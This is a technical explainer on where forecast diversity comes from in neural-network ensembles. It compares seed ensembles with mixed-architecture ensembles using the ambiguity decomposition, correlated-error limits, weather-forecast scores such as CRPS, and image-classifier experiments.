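# Random-Seed Ensembles and Mixed-Architecture Ensembles: Where Forecast Diversity Comes From

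## How ensembles turn disagreement into better forecasts

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same event that a forecaster combines into one, usually by averaging them. Each forecast, or the model behind it, is called a member. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one member puts tomorrow's temperature two degrees too high and another puts it two degrees too low, their mean is right. An error that all the members share remains in the average.

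There are two main ways to build an ensemble of neural networks that make different errors. A seed ensemble consists of networks with the same design, trained separately with only the random seed changed. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. A mixed-architecture ensemble combines networks of different designs. Retraining one design takes computer time but no new design work, so it is useful to know how much of the possible gain it delivers and whether different architectures add anything that more seeds cannot.

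FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind, combines a seed ensemble with random noise. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes four networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. A full forecast has 56 members, 14 from each network, and each member uses the same network for all 15 days. The random noise makes the 14 forecasts from one network differ. Each network took about three days to train on a large bank of chips.

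### What a seed changes and what an architecture changes

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations set by numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A different seed leads to different final weights, which may fit the training data about as well but still give different answers on new data. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) cite a standard textbook's view that random starting weights are often enough to make errors partly independent. The degree of independence varies from task to task.

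A seed can also produce a faulty network. While checking FGN, Alet and colleagues found that the network from one seed was unstable in rollouts, which are long forecasts where each output of the model becomes its next input. They discarded that network and trained a replacement.

A network's architecture determines which calculations it performs. A graph network passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh, while a convolutional network applies the same small filter across a map. Mixing architectures can help because a pattern that is hard for one design to learn, whatever the random seed, may not be hard for another.

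Published models rarely allow a clean test of it. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, describes several that differ in much else besides:

| Model | Network design | Grid spacing | Vertical levels | Time steps and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler (2022) | Graph network | 1° | 13 | 6-hour steps; training on rollouts of up to 3 days |
| GraphCast | Graph network on nested meshes | 0.25° | 37 | Training on rollouts of up to 3 days |
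| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | 0.25° | 13 | Four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours |
| FuXi | Transformer | 0.25° | 13 | Separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15 |
| SphericalCNN | Convolutions on a sphere | 1.4° by 0.7° | 7 | Not described |
| NeuralGCM | Physics equations with learned parts | 0.7° or 1.4° | 32 | Finer version gives one forecast, coarser version an ensemble |

Keisler's model and GraphCast have similar structures, but GraphCast's grid is four times as fine in each direction and has almost three times as many levels. Pangu-Weather and FuXi both use transformers and the same grid spacing, but they divide up the forecast period differently. Pangu-Weather's training data end in 2017, while those of the GraphCast version in the benchmark end in 2019. If an ensemble of such models beat a seed ensemble, the improvement might come from the architectures, the grids,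 the data or the training schemes. Isolating the effect of architecture would require an experiment that holds the rest fixed.

### The squared-error identity

When the score is squared error, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it to make precise the observation that a million identical networks are no more informative than one. Write y for the outcome, x₁ to x_M for the forecasts of the M members, and x̄ for their mean. Each member's error splits in two:

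xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − y)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − y)

Now take the average over all members. The last term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the mean therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared deviation from the mean. Averaging each term over many forecasts gives the same equation for mean squared error (MSE). The subtracted term is the ensemble's predictive diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby called it the ambiguity, and the equation is called the ambiguity decomposition. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same steps for weighted averages, where the weights must sum to one.

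If three members forecast 18, 20 and 25 degrees, their mean is 21. If the outcome is then 22, the members' squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average 9.67, while the squared error of the mean is only 1. The gain from averaging the forecasts is 8.67, which equals their diversity, the average of their squared deviations from the mean (9, 1 and 16). If the outcome were 30 instead, the members' average squared error would be 89.67 and the mean's would be 81, so the gain would still be 8.67. Diversity depends only on the forecasts, so forecasters can measure it before they know the outcome.

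The ensemble mean's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared deviation from the mean, so it can never exceed the members' average. It can easily exceed the best member's squared error, though. If two members forecast temperatures that are 1 and 5 degrees too high, their mean is 3 degrees too high. Its squared error is 9, compared with 13 for the average of the two members and 1 for the better member.

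Krogh and Vedelsby also use the identity to show that diversity cannot exceed the members' average squared error, so members that disagree widely must be far off on average. But close agreement does not show that the members are accurate, because they may all share one large error. Krogh and Vedelsby expected this of strongly biased networks, which learn similar functions and agree even on inputs far from their training data.

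Krogh and Vedelsby recommend making networks disagree, provided that their individual errors do not grow, and the first method they list is to mix networks of different topologies (architectures). Their experiment instead trained five identical small networks to learn a square wave from 200 examples, withholding a different set of examples from each network. Withholding 40 examples per network made the training sets more distinct but also smaller. The ensemble's error was the same as with nothing withheld, so the higher error of the individual networks cancelled any benefit from the extra disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby add that in other set-ups withholding examples could help or hurt. They also left out ensembles in which fewer than four of the five networks had trained properly, and those failures were common when no examples were withheld.

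This is why Wood and colleagues argue against maximising diversity and treat it as one quantity to balance against the members' own errors. They also warn that people often cite the identity to explain why all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and the arithmetic mean; classification losses such as cross-entropy need their own version. The identity covers averaged probabilities if the score is squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to forecasts of yes-or-no questions, with the outcome written as 0 or 1.

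### Why correlated errors set a floor

The identity describes an ensemble that already exists. To predict what more members would bring, one needs to know how far their errors move together. Suppose that every member's error averages zero and has variance σ², and that every pair of members has the same error correlation ρ, where 1 means identical patterns of error and 0 unrelated ones. The variance of the mean's error is then the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

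[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

With errors that average zero, this variance is the MSE of the mean. *Random Forests*, a chapter in the statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, opens with an equivalent formula to explain a method that averages many decision trees. For ρ between 0 and 1, we can treat each error as the sum of a common part with variance ρσ², the same for all members, and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over more members shrinks the contribution of the private parts toward zero but leaves the common part unchanged. The MSE of the mean therefore cannot fall below ρσ², and lowering that floor requires members that are more accurate or less correlated.

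The following figures are hypothetical. The members of the first two ensembles are equally accurate, with σ² = 1. The members of the third are less correlated but also less accurate, with σ² = 1.6.

| Members | ρ = 0.8, σ² = 1 | ρ = 0.5, σ² = 1 | ρ = 0.5, σ² = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

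The first column can represent a seed ensemble and the others mixed architectures. When members are equally accurate, a mixed ensemble of ten has an MSE of 0.55, compared with 0.82 for ten seeds, and adding more seeds can't close the gap. But if using different architectures means accepting members with an MSE of 1.6, the mixed ensemble's MSE rises to 0.88. In this example, it is then worse than the seed ensemble at every size, because both have a floor of 0.80 and the seed ensemble approaches it faster. With ten members, the mixed ensemble is better only if each member's MSE is below about 1.49, which corresponds to an RMSE (the square root of the MSE) some 22% above that of the seed members.

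Clemen and Winkler (1985) described the same problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They treated a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and found the upper limits on that number "remarkably low". Under the formula above, ten members with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent members, and adding more members cannot raise that number above 1.25. At ρ = 0.5, the limit is two.

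Random forests apply the formula. At each branching point, a tree can choose only from a random handful of the input variables. This makes any two trees less alike but may make each tree somewhat noisier, and mixing architectures involves the same tradeoff. According to the chapter, members produced by one random procedure all have the same expected bias, the part of an error that persists on average, so averaging them does not reduce it. This applies to networks that differ only in their random seeds. Networks of different designs can have biases that partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

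Real ensembles do not fit the formula exactly because members differ in accuracy, some pairs are more alike than others, and ρ depends on the forecast variable and lead time.

### Three sources of forecast spread

So far the aim has been a better single forecast, but weather services also want to know how uncertain that forecast is. They estimate this from the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, note that in machine learning an ensemble is any set of models whose average predicts better, even if no single member is realistic, whereas in weather forecasting each member should be a possible future state of the atmosphere.

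An ensemble's spread can come from its starting states. Nobody knows the present weather exactly, and in a chaotic atmosphere small differences grow. According to *WeatherBench 2*, the European forecasting centre ECMWF runs one unperturbed forecast and 50 from slightly altered starting states. It finds these alterations partly by repeating its analysis of the observations with perturbed inputs and partly by computing singular vectors, the small changes that grow fastest. Scher and Messori report that the repeated analyses alone give too little spread.

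Spread can also come from uncertainty about the model, because the data and the training method do not determine which model is right. The four networks of FGN represent this uncertainty, and four different architectures would too.

The remaining source of forecast diversity is randomness generated during the run. It represents processes that the model cannot resolve or that its inputs do not determine. ECMWF randomly perturbs the effects of its approximate physics during the forecast. FGN draws 32 random numbers at every six-hour step and uses them to alter the network's internal calculations over the whole globe at once. All FGN members start from the same two recent weather states.

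*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment why it is useful to separate the sources of spread. The experiment used a small chaotic system in which eight slow variables interact with many fast ones. The forecast models were given only the slow variables and had to approximate the effect of the fast ones. The researchers made 20 perturbed copies of each of 300 starting states and ran each copy 20 times with different random numbers. This let them divide the spread into parts due to the starting state, the model and the interaction of the two. They could not have separated these parts if they had run each copy only once with its own random numbers, as many operational systems do.

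A model with no randomness, whose members differed only in their starting states, showed too little spread for the size of its errors. Models with random noise that persisted from one step to the next came closest to the right amount. In another version, the researchers fitted a cubic curve and let its four coefficients vary over the range that the data allowed. With a long training record, that range shrank almost to a point, and the members hardly differed until chaos magnified the small differences. More data removed nearly all the uncertainty about the coefficients but left the fast variables as unpredictable as before. A neural network has far more weights than a cubic curve has coefficients, and networks trained from different seeds need not converge in this way. The researchers doubt that their numbers apply to full weather models, but the distinction between uncertainty about the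 model and uncertainty about the weather still applies. Retraining samples uncertainty about the model, which may be a small share of the uncertainty about the weather.

The sources are less clearly separated in neural networks than in physics-based models. Scher and Messori observe that a network learns from imperfect records of past weather, so errors in those records end up in its weights.

### Why networks can agree while the weather is uncertain

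The choice of training loss can hide uncertainty altogether. Wood and colleagues give the standard result that the best forecast under squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that could follow from the given inputs. Suppose a front is equally likely to pass before or after noon, and the noon temperature will be 20 degrees if it passes before and 10 if it passes after. A forecast of 15 is always wrong by 5, for an MSE of 25, while a forecast of 10 or 20 is right half the time and wrong by 10 otherwise, for an MSE of 50. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards 15, a temperature that will not occur.

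Training to minimize RMSE pushes every network toward the average of the possible outcomes, whatever its seed and, if the design is good enough, whatever its architecture. If that average is 15 degrees, ten networks could all forecast almost exactly 15, with a spread near zero and a typical error of 5 degrees. On weather maps, this effect appears as blur. Alet and colleagues describe blurring as a common but unphysical way for AI models to lower their RMSE, and say that models giving a single forecast typically produce something close to the average.

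The example also shows that errors can be highly correlated even when the network designs are not flawed. All ten networks are 5 degrees too warm on the same days and 5 degrees too cold on the others, so ρ is close to 1, but no network with the same inputs could have done better.

If the members instead come from a model that draws 10 or 20 at random with the correct probabilities, each has an MSE of 50, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they are all compared with the same outcome. By the formula, the mean of ten members has an MSE of 27.5, which is much lower than the average member's but slightly higher than the 25 of a single network that forecasts 15. The random model also shows the two possible temperatures and their probabilities, which a score for the mean does not measure.

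### Spread–skill ratio and CRPS

Forecasters use other scores for that purpose. The spread–skill ratio compares the spread with the RMSE of the ensemble mean. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on an earlier Google DeepMind weather model, includes a correction for ensemble size:

spread–skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE of the mean

The correction accounts for sampling error in the mean of a small ensemble. In the front example, ten random members have a typical spread of 5 and their mean has an RMSE of 5.24, so the corrected ratio is exactly 1. A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is overconfident, or underdispersed, and a ratio above 1 means that its spread is too wide. For example, ten members with a spread of 1.5 degrees, whose mean has an RMSE of 2 degrees, would have a corrected ratio of 0.79.

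Other papers would calculate a different ratio from the same forecasts. *WeatherBench 2* leaves out the correction, which would give 0.75 here. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) subtracts the estimated sampling error from the squared error of the mean, which would give 0.77. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (Yang, Briant and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, the average absolute difference between members divided by their average absolute error. Small differences between ratios from different papers may therefore come only from the formulas used.

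*Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) states that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a well-calibrated forecast. An ensemble with the same spread every day could be far too wide in calm weather and far too narrow in storms, and its ratio could still average 1. A constant bias in the forecasts also distorts the ratio.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole set of members against the outcome, and lower is better. For two independent draws X and X′ from the forecast and an outcome y, it is

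CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second rewards spread, and the two are balanced so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the true distribution. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error. In the front example, the network that always forecasts 15 scores 5. The random model's members miss by 5 on average and differ from each other by 5 on average, so its score approaches 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 as the number of members grows. Its CRPS is half that of the single forecast, although the RMSE of its mean is no better.

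The CRPS has two versions for a finite ensemble. The earlier hypothetical members, 18, 20 and 25, have an average absolute error of 3 when the outcome is 22. The three pairs differ by 2, 7 and 5. The first version counts each pair in both orders, along with each member's zero distance from itself, so the average difference is 28/9. Subtracting half of that from the average error gives a score of 3 − 1.56 = 1.44. The second version, the "fair" CRPS, leaves out the zeros, so the average difference is 28/6 and the score is 3 − 2.33 = 0.67. It estimates what an unlimited number of members from the same source would score, which removes the penalty for having only three.

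The fair CRPS assumes that ensemble members are independent draws, and a seed ensemble can break that assumption. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on the fair CRPS, using two members at a time from one network. For their main evaluation they used the uncorrected CRPS, because taking exactly 14 members from each of four networks differs from drawing 56 independently.

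## Seeds, settings and architectures compared in image classifiers

The comparison of seeds and architectures comes from work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers can retrain these networks many times with modest computing power and check every answer against a label. Between 2016 and 2021, they went from changing only the seed to changing the training settings, then the architecture, and finally the training data.

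### Deep ensembles

Papers on image classifiers usually call a seed ensemble a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) sets out the standard recipe, which is to train several networks of one design, five by default, each with its own seed, and average their class probabilities. The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, one that, like the CRPS, is best on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

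Each network sees the whole training set. Ensembles of decision trees often use bagging instead, where each member trains on a random resample that contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse and that changing the seed was enough for good performance.

Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and up to ten copies of the Inception network. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, averaged over the classes.

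| Networks averaged | Images misclassified | Brier score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 |

Five networks give almost 90% of the accuracy gain of ten. The Brier score follows the pattern that the correlation formula predicts, a constant plus a term that shrinks as 1/M, where M is the number of networks. Fitting this pattern to the scores for one and two networks gives 0.271 + 0.046/M, which predicts 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten, very close to the measured values. On this estimate, even an unlimited number of seeds would remove only about 15% of a single network's Brier score. The rest must come partly from ambiguous pictures that no classifier could label with certainty and partly from mistakes that the networks make with every seed, but the scores alone don't show how much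 comes from each.

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), deep ensembles and their extensions still set the standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, although methods that need less computation provide much of the benefit.

### How far apart two seeds end up

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked why ensembles whose members differ only in their seed work so well. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained two small convolutional networks, which reached 64% and 71% accuracy, and a deeper one called ResNet20, which reached 90%. They repeated some tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet.

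To compare the weights of two trained networks, they treated each network's weights as one long vector and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To compare predictions, they measured the share of test images that the networks labeled differently. The second measure is necessary because very different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight vector without changing any predictions.

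Checkpoints from a single training run had similar weight vectors and made similar predictions. Networks trained from different seeds had weight vectors almost at right angles and disagreed on many more images.

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Fort and colleagues also tested less demanding ways to get varied predictions from one trained network. They moved its weights in random directions, switched off random units (dropout), or redrew the weights from a normal distribution fitted to their values late in training. They tried two versions of the last method, one that treated every weight separately and one that kept the main directions in which the weights had moved together. The predictions of all these samples stayed close to those of the original network, even when the weights had moved a long way.

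Different seeds also produced much more diversity than the other methods on unfamiliar pictures. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and measured how far the predicted probabilities of five members diverged from their average. The divergence was 0.384 for five seeds, about 0.15 for checkpoints from one run or random steps around one solution, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two normal distributions.

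Fort and colleagues explain this by picturing the training loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with many valleys of about equal depth. Training takes a network down into one valley, and networks in the same valley give mostly the same answers. Sampling around a trained network explores its valley, while training from a new seed usually leads to another. Earlier work had found winding paths between valleys along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that the predictions changed along it even though accuracy hardly did.

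A seed controls a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. When the two were varied separately, starting weights contributed more disagreement than data order, and varying both gave more than varying either alone. On graphics processors, even runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with somewhat different predictions, because of small variations in the hardware's arithmetic. On Google's TPU chips, such runs produced identical networks.

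The result depends on training each network from scratch. Developers now build many networks by fine-tuning copies of one large pretrained model. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that members fine-tuned from a shared model tend to settle in the same low-loss region, which leaves too little diversity for a useful gain. Changing the seed for fine-tuning alters a network much less than changing it at the start of training.

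Fort and colleagues contrasted seed ensembles with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights and in practice often cover only one valley. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) disputes this contrast, arguing that a deep ensemble is itself a kind of Bayesian neural network. This changes how the experiment is interpreted, but not the disagreements it measured.

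### Why researchers divide disagreement by the error rate

Two networks can disagree simply because both are bad. When both label an image correctly they must agree, so accurate networks have few chances to differ, while poor networks can each be wrong in their own way. Fort and colleagues worked out how often two networks would disagree if their answers were unrelated apart from their accuracy. For accuracies a and b and C classes, the share is

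a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right. The last covers images that both get wrong with different labels.

With ten classes, two unrelated networks with 90% accuracy would disagree on 19% of images, and two with 64% accuracy would disagree on 58%. The weaker pair looks three times as diverse by this measure, although neither pair shares any errors beyond chance. Dividing disagreement by the error rate gives normalized disagreement, and the two pairs then score much closer together, at 1.89 and 1.60.

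The correction is only partial, because weaker members can still look more diverse after the division. Suppose someone copies a network with 90% accuracy and randomly changes the copy's predicted labels until its accuracy falls to 80%. By another of Fort and colleagues' formulas, the copy disagrees with the original on 11% of images, for a normalized disagreement of 0.56, even though it has learned nothing that the original had not.

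Fort and colleagues compared networks on what they call the diversity–accuracy plane. They chose one trained network as the reference and plotted every other network by its accuracy and its normalized disagreement with the reference. The curve for unrelated networks marks the upper limit of disagreement, and the curve for randomly corrupted copies of the reference marks a lower limit. Samples taken around the reference became more diverse only as they became less accurate. Networks trained from new seeds were about as accurate as the reference and much more diverse than the samples, and their advantage grew with harder datasets and stronger networks.

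The networks trained from different seeds shared one training recipe, so their accuracy was well matched. Their diversity was still below the upper limit, which left room for ensemble members that differ more. Fort and colleagues tested each network design separately, so they did not look for such members by mixing architectures.

### Varying the training settings

An intermediate step is to keep the architecture and change the settings of the training run, known as hyperparameters. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, varied settings such as the dropout rate and the strength of the penalty on large weights. They built what they call a hyper-deep ensemble in these steps:

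1. Train many networks with randomly chosen settings.
2. Pick a few of them greedily, each time adding the network that most improves the ensemble's score on validation images kept out of training.
3. Retrain each chosen setting with several seeds.
4. Run the greedy selection again on the enlarged pool.

The comparison ensemble used the best single setting from the same search and varied only the seed. The table shows the normalized disagreement for two simple networks, one fully connected and the other a small convolutional network called LeNet. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

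| Dataset and network | Seeds only, 3 members | Seeds only, 5 members | Hyper-deep, 3 members | Hyper-deep, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.570 | 0.573 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.588 | 0.702 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.656 |

Varying the settings raised disagreement in every row. Going from three seeds to five hardly changed disagreement, as expected, because it is averaged over pairs and each new seed differs from the others by about as much as they differ from each other. In hyper-deep ensembles, the same increase in size raised disagreement in three of the four rows, which Wenzel and colleagues attribute to the more varied pool. However, the standard errors are large, up to 0.11 for the seed ensembles.

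The gain in accuracy was smaller. With three LeNet networks on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 92.0% when only the seed varied, 92.4% when only the settings varied, and 92.6% when both did. With four ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100, the seed ensemble reached 72.6% and the hyper-deep ensemble 74.2%, compared with 68.2% for a single network. On the easier CIFAR-10, the two ensembles reached 93.7% and 94.0%. Across the small-network experiments, the improvement over seed ensembles was statistically clear for accuracy and for the probability assigned to the correct class, but not for calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

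The design does not isolate the effect of diversity. The greedy search accepts any network that helps the ensemble, whatever its own accuracy, so the design did not ensure that the members of the two kinds of ensemble were equally accurate. The seed ensemble also had no selection step, and choosing the best combination from a pool can improve an ensemble even if the networks in the pool differ only in their seeds.

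### Varying the architecture

In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) did the same for architectures and ran the missing control. They drew designs from a catalogue of about 10¹⁸ convolutional networks, which are built from repeated blocks and differ in the operations and connections inside those blocks. One version of their method trains several hundred randomly chosen designs and greedily selects an ensemble from them. The other evolves the designs by repeatedly making small changes to networks that work well together. Because every network used the same training routine, this is one of the cleaner tests of architecture, though it covers only one family of designs.

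First they trained five random architectures with 20 seeds each and drew a map in which networks with similar predictions lie close together. The networks clustered by architecture. Fort and colleagues had found different seeds far apart on such a map, but the comparison was with checkpoints from a single run. Networks that differ only in seed are farther apart than those checkpoints but closer together than networks with different architectures.

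Zaidi and colleagues measured oracle loss as well as normalized disagreement. For each image, an oracle that knows the right label picks the member with the lowest loss. A member's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the right class. If three members give that class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, with an average of 1.03. The oracle's loss is 0.11, and the ensemble's is 0.69 because its averaged probability is 0.5. The ensemble's loss always lies between the oracle's and the members' average. A low oracle loss means that at least one member usually gives the right class a high probability, which is more likely if the members differ. But oracle loss also falls when the members are better or more numerous, so it is a fair measure of diversity only between ensembles of equal size and similar strength.

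The table compares ensembles of ten networks. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. DARTS and AmoebaNet are published architectures found by automated searches. The other fixed architecture was the best single network in a random search.

| Dataset | Members | Normalized disagreement | Oracle loss | Average member loss | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Seeds of the random-search design | 0.823 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 10.8% |
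| CIFAR-10 | Seeds of AmoebaNet | 0.947 | 0.103 | 0.552 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seeds of DARTS | 0.932 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied designs, random | 0.948 | 0.086 | 0.485 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied designs, evolved | 0.943 | 0.088 | 0.493 | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Seeds of the random-search design | 0.742 | 0.956 | 1.743 | 37.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Seeds of AmoebaNet | 0.737 | 0.987 | 1.764 | 38.5% |
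| Tiny ImageNet | Seeds of DARTS | 0.749 | 1.009 | 1.813 | 39.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Varied designs, random | 0.772 | 0.929 | 1.755 | 37.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Varied designs, evolved | 0.768 | 0.910 | 1.728 | 37.0% |

The comparisons did not match the strength of individual members. On CIFAR-10, the mixed-architecture ensembles had weaker members, more disagreement and clearly lower error than seed ensembles of the random-search design. Compared with seed ensembles of AmoebaNet, they had stronger members and slightly lower error, but ten copies of AmoebaNet disagreed about as much as ten different architectures. The effect of changing the seed therefore depends on the design, and high disagreement does not prove that the designs vary. On Tiny ImageNet, the best seed ensemble and the randomly varied ensemble performed almost equally well.

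To control for selection, Zaidi and colleagues trained many networks of one design on Tiny ImageNet with different seeds and applied the same greedy selection to them. This improved the seed ensembles, but with 400 trained networks each, both kinds of varied ensemble still had a lower loss than the best seed ensemble. Selection therefore accounts for part of the advantage, and architecture for some of the rest.

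They also used a smaller catalogue of 15,625 designs for which trained networks already existed, so they could identify the best design. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three networks with that design and different seeds had an error of 7.2%, compared with 7.6–7.7% for three networks of varied designs. On CIFAR-100, the varied networks had a much lower error, 23.3–23.5% compared with 26.4%.

Zaidi and colleagues also compared varied settings directly with varied architectures, in an experiment they call preliminary. The "corrupted" columns show results on test images with the heaviest level of damage such as blur, noise and fog. All ensembles had ten members.

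| What varies besides the seed | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 error, corrupted | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 43.3% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Learning rate and weight penalty | 8.1% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 67.2% |
| Depth and width only | 8.0% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 67.9% |
| Building blocks, random | 8.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 61.3% |
| Building blocks, evolved | 7.7% | 34.9% | 28.4% | 60.7% |

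On ordinary images, changing the settings did about as well as changing the architecture, and neither did much better than changing the seed. On damaged images, networks with different building blocks did clearly best. Making networks deeper or wider helped little on either kind of image. The seed-only row is at a disadvantage on damaged images, because the ensembles in the other rows were chosen by greedy selection on validation images with other kinds of damage. All the other rows used this selection, so it doesn't explain the advantage of new building blocks over new settings.

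Newer comparisons outside image classification also change several things at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares a seed ensemble with one whose members also differ slightly in architecture, using networks that predict vehicle paths. The mixed ensemble reduced the average position error from 0.65 to 0.58 and the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.08. Its members also differed in capacity, and the paper warns that the test does not isolate architecture.

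### From a new seed to new training data

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) makes the widest comparison, covering seeds, settings, architectures, training objectives and data on one scale. It pairs each of 82 models with the same ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy, and measures each pair's error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models gets right. These are the images on which an ensemble can gain or lose accuracy, depending on which model is more confident.

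Their main analysis addresses the matching problem by including only models with 74–78% accuracy. The table gives the range over the models in each group.

| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Models | Error inconsistency | Accuracy of the two-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
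| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training data | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

If two models were each right 76.5% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their error inconsistency (the share of images that exactly one of them gets wrong) would be 36%. For two models with the same error rate e and an error inconsistency d, the error correlation is 1 − d/[2e(1 − e)]. This gives a correlation of about 0.76 for a new seed, 0.67 for the average new architecture and 0.36 for the most different model. New architectures reduced the correlation noticeably, but most of the overlap remained.

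The members' accuracies span four percentage points, so stronger members could still explain some of the gains. Comparing members of similar accuracy helps rule this out. The retrained ResNet-50 had 76.2% accuracy and brought the pair to 77.3%. DPN-68, which has a different architecture, had 76.3% accuracy and brought the pair to 78.4%. The transformer ViT-B/16 was less accurate than either, at 74.6%, but brought the pair to 78.9%. In these cases, changing the architecture raised the pair's accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points more than changing the seed did.

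The groups are nested, which limits what one can attribute to architecture alone. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues retuned the settings for each new architecture, and models with different training data usually also had different objectives and architectures. ALIGN, the model with the highest error inconsistency, learned to match images with text on a separate dataset and never trained on ImageNet's labels. Its 83.4% ensemble accuracy reflects all of those changes. The groups also overlap, since ViT-B/16 differed from the ResNet-50 more than either model with a new objective did. The result for seeds comes from only one pair of models.

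Training on different data also changed which images the models got wrong. CLIP-S, another model trained on images and text from elsewhere, was better at man-made objects, while the ResNet-50 was better at animals and other natural subjects. Each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right, so averaging their predictions gave the right answer more often. Changing the architecture produced some of this specialization, though not by kind of object, and changing the seed produced almost none.

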